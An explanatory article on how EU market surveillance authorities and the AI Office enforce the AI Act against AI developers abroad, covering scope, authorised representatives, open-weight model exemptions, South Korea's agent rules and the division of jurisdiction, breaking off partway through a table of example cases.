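# Market surveillance authorities and the enforcement of AI rules against developers abroad

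## What market surveillance is and how it came to cover AI

In European Union product law, market surveillance means that public authorities check products already on sale. Inspectors in each member state pick out toys, chargers or power tools from shops and websites, read the manufacturer's paperwork, test samples, and order the company to act when a product breaks the rules. Since August 2026, such authorities have also policed artificial intelligence under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI. They share the work with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the large models on which many AI products are built.

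Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. An authority in Dublin or Madrid may therefore have to enforce the Act against a firm whose engineers, servers and records are all outside the territory where the authority can act. Its tools come from the law on physical goods and are only partly suited to software from abroad.

### Selling first, checking afterwards

A manufacturer can sell an ordinary product in the EU without anyone's permission. It works out which rules apply, tests the product against them, signs a declaration of conformity and prints the letters CE on the casing. Certain riskier products first need a certificate from an independent testing body. The rest go on sale based on the manufacturer's own declaration, and public authorities get involved afterwards.

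The general law for that later stage is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), or the Market Surveillance Regulation. Every member state must designate at least one authority, which checks documents and, where appropriate, runs physical and laboratory tests on samples. No authority can test everything, so each has to choose products by risk, considering the known hazards of the product type, the company's past record, consumer complaints and media reports.

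A company found in breach must take corrective action, meaning anything that ends the breach, from rewriting a manual to redesigning a part. Withdrawal goes further and stops a product in the supply chain from reaching more customers. A recall seeks the return of units that customers already have. The company normally gets the first chance to fix the problem, and the authority imposes its own measures if the company doesn't.

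This puts little burden on honest manufacturers, but it only works if authorities can reach someone responsible for the product. The regulation therefore forbids the sale of many goods, including toys, machinery and radio equipment, unless a company or person established in the Union takes on that role. This may be the manufacturer, the importer or a representative with a written mandate. If there is none of these in the Union, the role falls to the warehouse firm that packs and dispatches the goods. This requirement does not apply under the AI Act, which has its own rule on representatives.

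### How Article 74 makes a product of an AI system

The EU mostly reused its existing market surveillance rules to enforce the AI Act. A short provision, reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems. The word "product" in that regulation now covers every AI system within the AI Act's scope. "Economic operator", the regulation's term for a business with duties, now covers all the operators under the Act, including developers in other countries. An authority used to dealing with faulty chargers can therefore use familiar powers on software, some of them remotely.

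The Act also copies the first half of the method, in which the maker declares that its own product complies. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act as revised in July 2026. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For the listed uses other than biometrics, the developer assesses its own system by "internal control", with no outside body involved. It then draws up a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and applies a CE marking, which can be digital. The market surveillance authority may well be the first outside body with official powers to examine such a system.

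Some older concepts of market surveillance had to be broadened to cover AI. Software cannot be physically returned to the manufacturer, so recalling an AI system includes taking it out of service or disabling it. The risks that justify intervention include risks to fundamental rights, since a hiring tool can discriminate without injuring anyone. Change over time is harder to deal with. An inspector can learn a good deal about a batch of chargers by testing a few, but the developer of an online system can alter it the day after the test. The Act therefore requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The developer is the first to judge whether an update meets this definition.

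### A laboratory, a recruitment tool and an employer

Suppose a laboratory in the United States trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. A Dutch company uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and sells it under its own brand. An employer in Spain uses the tool to decide whom to interview.

The laboratory has made a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The model is of little use to a recruiter until the Dutch company adds an interface, instructions and a specific task, which turn it into an AI system. Both firms are "providers", the laboratory of the model and the Dutch company of the system, because each develops something and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges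 for it. The Dutch company is also a "downstream provider" because its system integrates a model. The employer is the "deployer" because it uses the tool under its own authority and for professional purposes.

The tool is high-risk. The annex lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications", and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or poses no significant risk for similar reasons. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks candidates almost certainly profiles them.

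So the Dutch company must carry out the assessment and sign the declaration. The Spanish employer has lighter duties under Osborne Clarke's text. It must follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and alert the provider and the authority.

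These roles can change. If the employer used the laboratory's own general chatbot to rank candidates instead of the Dutch product, it would be changing the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and the law would treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The laboratory would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but it would have to give the employer documentation and technical access unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A developer abroad can therefore shift much of its responsibility to a customer in Europe through its terms of use.

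### Why models have a separate regime

Article 74 covers AI systems, and the laboratory's model is not one. A practical reason for treating it differently is that inspectors judge a product largely against its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model may run the recruitment tool, a tutoring app and a programming assistant. If it had a serious flaw, authorities in 27 member states could each find it in a different product and separately investigate the same laboratory.

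The Act sets out the duties of model providers in a separate chapter, which the Commission has exclusive power to enforce through the AI Office. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The Dutch company needs this information to vouch for its tool, because the model is the tool's main component. Providers that release a model openly, with its parameters public, are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and from supplying the information for downstream providers, unless the model belongs to the most capable class.

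That class consists of models with "systemic risk". This means risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible harm to health, security, rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate models on its own initiative. Providers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The Commission has in mind large-scale harms such as chemical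 or biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

This regime keeps some features of product law. The Commission can ask for documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. The two regimes are not fully separate, because the AI Office now also supervises certain AI systems, mainly those where the same provider made the system and the underlying model.

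### What applies when

Most of the original Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to give businesses time to work with technical standards and guidelines, many of them still unfinished.

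| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans on AI practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers; the provisions on national penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over model providers, including fines; market surveillance of AI systems; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
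| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Model providers thus had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. That year ended when the AI Office and national authorities began enforcement, which the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's powers cover prohibited practices as well as models, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert the law firm WSGR published the following day.

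In early December 2026, the Commission can demand documents from the American laboratory, examine its model and fine it. If the model reached the EU market before August 2025, the laboratory has until August 2027 to comply, but developers replace their models so often that this exemption matters less each month. No authority can hold the Dutch company's tool to the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027. An authority could act now if the tool also inferred the emotions of people at work, which is a prohibited practice, or if it questioned applicants through a chatbot that passed for a human. A tool on sale before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, which gives a company some reason to launch before that date and put off major design changes.

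Oddly, the part of the Act closest to ordinary product law, which would apply to a company in the Netherlands, is mostly not yet in force, while the newest part, which applies largely to companies overseas, already is.

Having legal powers does not mean that authorities are equipped to use them. Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named a national contact point for only eight of the 27, and three of those designations still awaited final adoption. OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, relays the Commission's caution that enforcement will depend on states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official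 promised model providers a "constructive dialogue", which suggests that the AI Office will talk to them before it turns to penalties.

### Why distance matters

Product law has a physical checkpoint for goods from abroad. A container of chargers, for example, must go through a customs procedure called release for free circulation before anyone can sell its contents in the EU. *Products Entering the Union Market*, the Market Surveillance Regulation's chapter on border checks, requires customs officers to hold back goods that lack the required documents or labels, or that carry a false CE marking. The officers then notify the market surveillance authorities. Those authorities must also ask customs to stop goods when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or a serious risk. There is usually also an importer, with an address and a warehouse that an inspector can visit.

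The laboratory's model stays on servers that may all be in the United States. Only the text of the job applications and the resulting rankings cross the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. There may also be no importer, which the AI Act defines as a company in the Union that places a foreign-branded system on the market. Importers of high-risk systems must check the paperwork first, but a customer who subscribes on the developer's own website buys without one. EU law still applies to the sale, because an online offer aimed at users in the Union counts as making a product available there, but the authority has no goods to seize.

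A laboratory that hosts its model can switch it off for every customer in Europe within minutes, so an authority needs to persuade or compel only that company, although it is abroad. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the laboratory cannot switch those copies off. Many copies will be inside the EU, where authorities have full powers, but no one has a list of who holds them. Neither kind of model passes through a border post, so the Act has to rely on a foreign provider's duty to appoint a representative in the Union, and on businesses already there, like the Dutch company.

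## Bringing a developer abroad under the law

Before an authority can pursue a foreign developer, it has to establish that the AI Act applies to the company and find someone in the EU who must answer for it. The first task is usually easier because the Act has a broad scope. In some situations, a company abroad has duties under the Act but nobody in the EU has to respond to the authority about them.

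### Who falls within Article 2

Article 2(1) applies the law based on what a company does in the EU, not where it has its offices. In Osborne Clarke's text, it covers any provider, wherever based, that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers deployers located in the EU, as well as providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The other groups covered are importers, distributors, representatives of foreign providers, manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product under their own brand, and people in the EU whom a system affects.

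Most cases against a developer abroad will depend on whether it placed a system or model on the Union market. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a system or model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act also covers a system that a provider "puts into service", either by supplying it directly to a deployer for first use in the Union or by using it there itself.

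The clause on output applies to AI systems and has no counterpart for models. Suppose someone in Chicago asks an American laboratory's chatbot for a market report and emails the result to a colleague in Paris, who uses it. The chatbot is a system, so on a literal reading the Act now covers it. The duties for models, such as the copyright policy and the tests for systemic risk, still do not apply if the laboratory has never supplied the model in the EU. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, accordingly treats the Act as applying to a model provider only if the provider has placed a model on the EU market.

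The Act exempts some AI even when it has a link to the EU, mainly AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Systems released under free and open-source licences are also exempt, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency duties.

### Ways onto the EU market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these terms for models, but they are not binding. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that ignores them can therefore expect a dispute.

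In that document the European Commission (2025) lists many ways to place a model on the market. A developer does so when it first offers the model in the Union through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), a cloud service or a software library. Uploading the model to a public repository for download also counts, as does copying it onto a customer's own machines. Building the model into a website's chatbot or an app in an app store counts too, even if the developer doesn't offer the model separately.

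The Act therefore clearly applies to a US laboratory that hosts its model and sells access to Europeans. The laboratory is the provider of a model on the EU market, and if it runs its own chatbot there, it is also the provider of an AI system. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company can still contest whether the Act applies to it in court, as the American face-search company Clearview AI has done with European data-protection law.

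When several companies have contributed to the same model, the Commission has rules of thumb for identifying the provider. If a developer uploads its model to somebody else's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository's operator. A company that pays another firm to develop a model and then markets it is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

The Act can also apply when the American laboratory's model reaches Europe through another company. If the laboratory supplies the model to a Dutch software company, it has placed the model on the EU market. If it supplies the model only to a Canadian company that builds it into an app, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once that company puts the app on sale there. The Commission normally regards the laboratory as the model's provider in this case, so the laboratory can have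 duties under the Act because of its customer's sales.

### A developer that blocks European users

Under the guidelines, the laboratory is not the provider if it has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover integration into systems intended for the EU. The company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU then counts as the provider of both the model and the system.

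Suppose a developer blocks European internet addresses and its contracts forbid customers to use the model in products for the EU, but the Canadian company builds its app on the model anyway and sells it in Germany. Under the Commission's reading, the Canadian company now has a model provider's duties for a model it did not train. If the model has systemic risk, these include protecting infrastructure that belongs to someone else. The company could hardly do this without help from the developer, which has refused to deal with Europe. In practice, the rule probably pushes such a company towards another model. If the company goes ahead regardless, the AI Office can pursue it as the legally responsible party, but the company holds little of the evidence.

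The guidelines do not specify what counts as a clear exclusion. A contract term that explicitly covers downstream products seems the minimum, since blocking European internet addresses would not stop a customer in Toronto from selling such a product in Europe. It is also unclear whether an exclusion counts if a developer forbids European use in its contract but knowingly earns fees from a customer's European sales. The AI Office could argue that an exclusion the developer doesn't enforce is not unequivocal, but no court has ruled on the point.

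A developer cannot use the exclusion to avoid its duties while selling directly to a company in the EU, because that sale places the model on the EU market. If a few Europeans get around a block with a VPN, that probably does not place the model on the market, since under EU law it matters whether the seller aims its offer at users in the Union.

### Testing and internal use before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory in California can test its own model for weaknesses there without any European duties, but a pilot of a recruitment tool with real applicants in Spain falls outside the exemption.

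Lawyers differ on when the Act starts to apply to models. Bird & Bird starts from the position that it applies to a model provider only once the model is on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that a developer may have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk earlier, before training ends, if it can foresee that the model will pass the computing threshold. It adds that the duties to manage systemic risk cover a model's whole life cycle, which the Commission counts from the first large pre-training run.

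The two readings can be partly reconciled. The Commission's FAQ refers to notification of models "to be placed on the EU market", which suggests that a laboratory must notify during training if it plans a European launch, but not otherwise. Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can ask how the laboratory managed risks during development. This leaves a practical weakness, since only the laboratory knows its plans for Europe while it is training the model.

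The text of the Act gives weak support to The Next Web's August 2026 report that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models before their release in the EU. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, but it does not expressly cover unreleased models, and the exemption in Article 2(8) suggests that the power does not extend to them. A laboratory might still agree to an early evaluation to avoid trouble at launch, and the Commission encourages informal cooperation during training.

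Internal use is the most contestable part. The European Commission's guidelines count it as placing a model on the market when the developer relies on the model for work essential to serving its customers, or when the use affects the rights of people in the Union. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to decide which European customers' accounts to close would seem to meet this description. The case is less clear for a laboratory that uses the model to write code for its public chatbot, because it could argue that the model was useful but not essential.

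A more basic objection is that the Act defines placing on the market as a form of supply on the Union market, and a company that runs a model on its own servers in the United States has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission can answer that a developer could otherwise run a powerful model behind its European services indefinitely without any of the Act's duties for models. That is a good reason to want such a rule, but the guidelines cannot widen the Act, and the Court of Justice may not accept the Commission's reading.

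### The authorised representative

A foreign company that falls under the Act may need an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the authorities on its behalf. EU data-protection, cybersecurity and medical-device law contain similar requirements to appoint a representative, according to Friedl, co-author of a guide for the law firm Taylor Wessing. The AI Act requires only foreign providers of high-risk systems (Article 22) and general-purpose models (Article 54) to appoint one. A foreign company does not need a representative for a chatbot that is subject only to the transparency duties.

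The appointment must come before the product reaches the EU market. The two articles are similar, with some differences that matter in an investigation:

| | High-risk systems (Article 22) | General-purpose models (Article 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | From 2 December 2027 for the listed uses | Since 2 August 2025 |
| What the representative checks | That the provider has written the declaration of conformity and technical documentation and carried out the assessment | That the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, including those on systemic risk |
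| What it keeps for ten years | The declaration, documentation, any certificate and the provider's contact details | The documentation and the provider's contact details |
| What it supplies on a reasoned request | Proof of conformity, including logs under the provider's control, to the competent authority | Proof of compliance, to the AI Office |
| Whom it tells if it ends the mandate over a breach | The market surveillance authority and any certifying body | The AI Office |
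| Open-source exemption | None | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |

Under both articles, the mandate must allow authorities to address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. An authority can therefore write to an office in Dublin instead of one in San Francisco. The representative must also cooperate in any action the authorities take. For a model provider's representative, this includes action on other companies' systems that contain the model. If a national authority investigates the Dutch recruitment tool, it can ask the American laboratory's representative to help.

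The representative's checks for models are broader than its checks for high-risk systems. For a recruitment tool, it verifies that certain documents exist and that the provider has carried out an appropriate assessment. For a model with systemic risk, it must verify that the provider has tested the model, reduced the risks and secured its servers. Friedl notes that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents. A small firm paid to act as representative probably cannot judge a frontier laboratory's safety tests. It also depends on the laboratory for the material it checks, although the Act requires providers to enable their representatives to do the job.

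A representative that considers, or has reason to consider, its client in breach must end the mandate and immediately tell the authority why. This might alert the authority early, since the representative may see internal documents long before the authority does. But the authority then loses its contact in the EU just as the problem appears. Neither article gives the provider time to fix the breach first or covers who keeps the ten years of records after the representative leaves. The representative also loses a client by reporting a breach, so it has some reason not to look closely for one.

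### A Chinese open-weight model

The open-source exemption most affects developers that publish their weights. Suppose a laboratory in China uploads a model to a public repository, from which anyone in the EU can download it. The laboratory has placed the model on the EU market even though it charges nothing. If the model has no systemic risk and the release meets the conditions of the exemption, the laboratory does not have to appoint a representative in the EU or meet the documentation duties. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but if it does neither, the AI Office may have no representative in the EU to contact.

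The Commission reads the conditions strictly. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It may sell optional services alongside the free download, so the Chinese laboratory can charge for a hosted version of the model and keep the exemption. It loses the exemption if it offers the model only through its own paid platform. A licence that excluded Europeans would also fail, because anyone interested must have a right of access.

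The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory that publishes the weights of such a model needs a representative in the EU and has the same duties as an American laboratory that keeps its weights secret. The need for a representative can therefore depend on whether training took more than 10^25 operations, and the laboratory itself calculates how many it used.

A European company that retrains the downloaded model may itself become a provider. The Commission expects this when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, though it accepts that few modifications are currently this large. The new provider's duties cover only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

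When a company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. This limit can be oddly low. If the Chinese laboratory used 9 × 10^24 operations and published enough for others to work this out, a European company could use up to 3 × 10^24 in retraining before it became a provider. If the company could not estimate the total, the limit would be about ninety times lower. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, adds that the guidelines do not settle whether a series of smaller modifications counts together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

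Most European users of the model will stay far below these limits and will not be responsible for the model itself. They may still be providers of the systems they build on it. An authority can hold them to the rules for those systems, but they cannot supply records of how the laboratory in China trained the model.

### Whether the representative can be fined

Friedl's guide states that representatives may face fines themselves. This is right for high-risk systems. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the representative's obligations under Article 22.

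For a small firm, however, the maximum fine is the lower of the two. An independent representative with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €30,000, however large its client. The fine is for the representative's own failures, such as not keeping the documents. Neither Article 22 nor Article 99 makes it pay for the provider's breaches.

By contrast, the wording of the Act suggests that a general-purpose model provider's representative probably risks no fine of its own if it ignores the AI Office, and the Commission would have to fine the provider abroad. Article 101, under which the Commission fines companies over these models, applies only to providers, and Article 99 refers to representatives under Article 22 but not under Article 54. A member state might try to use its general power to penalise "operators", a term that includes representatives of model providers, but a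 national fine would be open to challenge because only the Commission may enforce the chapter containing Article 54.

Data-protection law has provided for EU representatives of foreign companies since 2018. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), a man sued the representative of an American database company over the company's handling of his data. The High Court in London struck out the claim because the law did not make a representative liable for its client's breaches. The ruling does not bind courts in the EU and concerned a different law, but the AI Act's wording on this kind of liability is no clearer. An authority therefore should not count on collecting a laboratory's fine from its representative.

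### When nobody is appointed

Failing to appoint a representative for a high-risk system is formal non-compliance under Article 83. The market surveillance authority first sets a deadline for the provider to appoint one. If the provider still does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system or have it withdrawn or recalled, even if it has not shown that the system is dangerous. For models, the Commission can request that the provider appoint a representative, and then that it restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the provider under Article 101.

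It is less certain that a provider of a high-risk system can be fined for failing to appoint an authorised representative. Friedl relies on the clause in Article 99 that covers the obligations of representatives, but the duty to appoint one belongs to the provider. The neighbouring clause on providers covers the duties listed in Article 16, and appointing a representative is not among them. Member states can set penalties for any infringement, so whether a provider can be fined may depend on national law. Data-protection law has a similar duty, and in 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for having no representative. The website published people's addresses and had no office in the EU.

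These measures share a difficulty, which is that the authority must send its demands to a company that has appointed nobody to receive them. Businesses in the EU may be easier to reach:

- An importer must check that the foreign provider has a representative before it places a high-risk system on the market. It must also hold certain documents, supply information and cooperate with the authority, and it faces the same maximum fines as a representative.
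- A distributor, such as a reseller, checks the CE marking, declaration and instructions but not the appointment. If it has reason to think the system breaks the requirements, it must stop supplying it until someone fixes the problem.
- A deployer must cooperate with the authority and hand over what it can, but it usually knows little about how the system works inside.

A reseller that puts its own brand on a high-risk system becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. If the reseller is European, an authority may not need to look for the foreign company that developed the system.

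None of this helps much with a model supplied on its own rather than as part of an AI system. The Act defines importers and distributors by reference to AI systems, so a European company that merely resells access to a foreign model is neither. The nearest substitute is the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models, so on a literal reading a laboratory in China would need an agreement with every European company that builds a high-risk system on its published weights. That is hard to imagine when companies download the model anonymously.

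### When only the output comes to Europe

The clause on output can apply to a company with no product on the EU market. Suppose the Spanish employer stops using the Dutch tool and hires a recruitment agency in India. The agency runs the applications through an Indian company's ranking software on servers in India and emails back a shortlist. Both the agency, as deployer, and the software company, as provider, fall within Article 2(1), because the employer uses the output in Spain. Without this clause, European companies could avoid the Act by sending the work abroad.

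The software company may not know where the shortlist went. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while Article 2 requires only that somebody uses it there. A court might rely on the recital to protect a provider that could not have foreseen the European use. The agency could not make that argument, because it knows where its client is.

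Enforcement would be difficult even if both companies were clearly in scope. The software company has no duty to appoint a representative, because it has not made a high-risk system available on the Union market. There is no importer or distributor either. The employer receives a list of names and does not operate the software, so it may not count as a deployer. An order to withdraw the system from the Spanish market would have no effect, because the system is not on that market. The authority could write to India, or ask the employer for its contract and emails, although the employer might have no duty under the Act to provide them. The high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply until December 2027, so no authority has yet had to enforce them in a case like this.

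### South Korea's domestic agents

South Korea also requires foreign AI companies to appoint someone local, but it selects them mainly by size. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems abroad that affect users or markets in the country, according to the law firm summary Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A foreign company without an office there must designate a domestic agent if it meets any one of these thresholds:

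- total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of more than one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, says a company may also need an agent if it has been fined for ignoring an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT to suspend a service or correct a breach. This extends the duty to smaller companies, but only after the ministry has reached and fined them without an agent.

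The agent must respond to government inquiries and handle safety reports. The Asia Business Daily, reporting on the draft decree, wrote that the agent can be a company or law firm based in South Korea, and gave OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that would need an agent. The newspaper also said the revenue thresholds match those in South Korea's existing laws on online services and personal data, so many large foreign companies should already know them.

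The penalties are small. A company that fails to appoint an agent faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to the news agency AJP. For a company just above the 1 trillion won threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum rate of 3% for a model provider would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much.

Sources differ on how soon South Korea can fine a company. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes fines in general as a penalty for ignoring a corrective order. Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In* (2026) describes a corrective order followed by a fine specifically for the rules on "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of high-risk systems. The APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, refers to a one-year grace period, so companies have had time to prepare in either case.

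ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, criticises the revenue and user thresholds as arbitrary. It argues that closer oversight should depend on whether a system is high-impact and should be the same for domestic and foreign companies. The thresholds are easier to apply, because a ministry can estimate a company's revenue or user numbers more easily than it can assess the risk of a system it has not examined. But they miss small companies with risky products. A small foreign company that sells a recruitment tool to a handful of Korean customers needs no agent in South Korea, whereas a foreign provider of the same tool in the EU will need a representative there from December 2027. The foreign developer of a chatbot with two million daily users in South Korea needs an agent there, however harmless the chatbot is. In the EU, the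 developer needs a representative only if the chatbot is high-risk or if it also provides the underlying model.

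## Deciding which authority takes the case

A developer that falls under the AI Act may have to deal with the AI Office in Brussels, a national authority, or both for different parts of the same product. Which authority is responsible depends mainly on who made the model, who made the system and what the system is for. The AI Omnibus changed this division of responsibility in July 2026 by rewriting Article 75(1), so a guide written before then may name the wrong authority.

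### Five questions to ask in order

1. Is the problem in the model itself, such as a missing copyright policy or a failure to test for systemic risk? The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, through the AI Office.
2. Is the problem an EU institution's or agency's own use or supply of an AI system? The European Data Protection Supervisor, which already oversees how these bodies handle personal data, takes the case.
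3. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? The AI Office supervises the system's provider.
4. Did the same company or corporate group develop both the system and the model underneath it? The AI Office supervises the provider here too, unless an exception applies.
5. If the answer to all of these is no, a national authority takes the case, and the system's purpose determines which one.

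The third question refers to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission designates a service as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated three more services on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That brought the total to 28, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. For AI in these services, it doesn't matter who developed the model.

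The fourth question covers most products that the leading laboratories sell under their own names. The 2024 version of Article 75 already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the model. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the AI Office is "exclusively competent" for these systems, including when the model and the system come from different companies within the same "undertaking", roughly a parent company and its subsidiaries. A laboratory therefore cannot change its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

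### The exceptions, and the customers who use the system

National authorities keep some systems even when one company made both the model and the system:

- systems related to products under the EU laws listed in the Act's first annex, such as medical devices and toys
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as safety components in electricity or water supply
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, in the last case for their regulated financial services
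- systems for the administration of justice.

The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that these areas often already have specialised supervisors. The exceptions apply only to the fourth question. If a system is part of a very large platform, Article 75(1) assigns its provider to the AI Office and lists no exceptions.

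The exception for police, border and financial bodies covers only systems these bodies *provide*. If a police force develops its own model and builds a system on it, a national authority supervises the system. If the force buys a system from a laboratory that also made the model, the AI Office still seems to supervise the laboratory, and the national authority supervises only the force's use of the system.

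The AI Office's exclusive power covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities still supervise a hospital, employer or town council that subscribes to a developer's chatbot. One complaint can therefore lead to two cases, with the AI Office examining how the developer built the system and a national authority examining how the customer used it.

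### Choosing among the national authorities

Most member states will have many market surveillance authorities. The existing authority for a regulated product is normally also responsible for high-risk systems related to that product, so a medical-device regulator checks diagnostic software. The financial supervisor is normally responsible for high-risk systems that banks and insurers supply or use in their financial services. Member states may choose another body in either case if they ensure coordination.

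The Act requires each member state to choose its data-protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions of independence, to oversee AI systems for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and elections. Governments can choose more freely for the other sensitive uses, including recruitment and education, so two countries may assign oversight of the same recruitment tool to quite different bodies.

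*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. Its examples of authorities with powers under the Act include the Hellenic Recycling Agency in Greece and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Most of the roughly 2,000 authorities seem to be regulators that already checked products such as lifts and fertilisers, so the count does not show that they are all ready to examine AI, and most may rarely see an AI case.

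Each member state must name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact, so that outsiders do not have to work out which authority to approach. A developer in California or a complainant in Madrid can start there. The contact point does not necessarily decide the case, and in some countries it will mostly forward letters to other authorities.

### Five cases

The table applies the procedure to five products. The high-risk rules for these uses do not apply yet, but the division of responsibility already matters for prohibited practices and transparency duties.

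| Product | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the customer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which an employer uses to rank job applicants | The AI Office supervises OpenAI | The national authority for recruitment systems |
| A Dutch company's recruitment tool, built on an American laboratory's model and used in Spain | A national authority supervises the Dutch company; the AI Office supervises the laboratory's model | The Spanish authority for recruitment systems |
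| A laboratory's software for reading X-rays, built on its own model | The national medical-device authority | The national medical-device authority |
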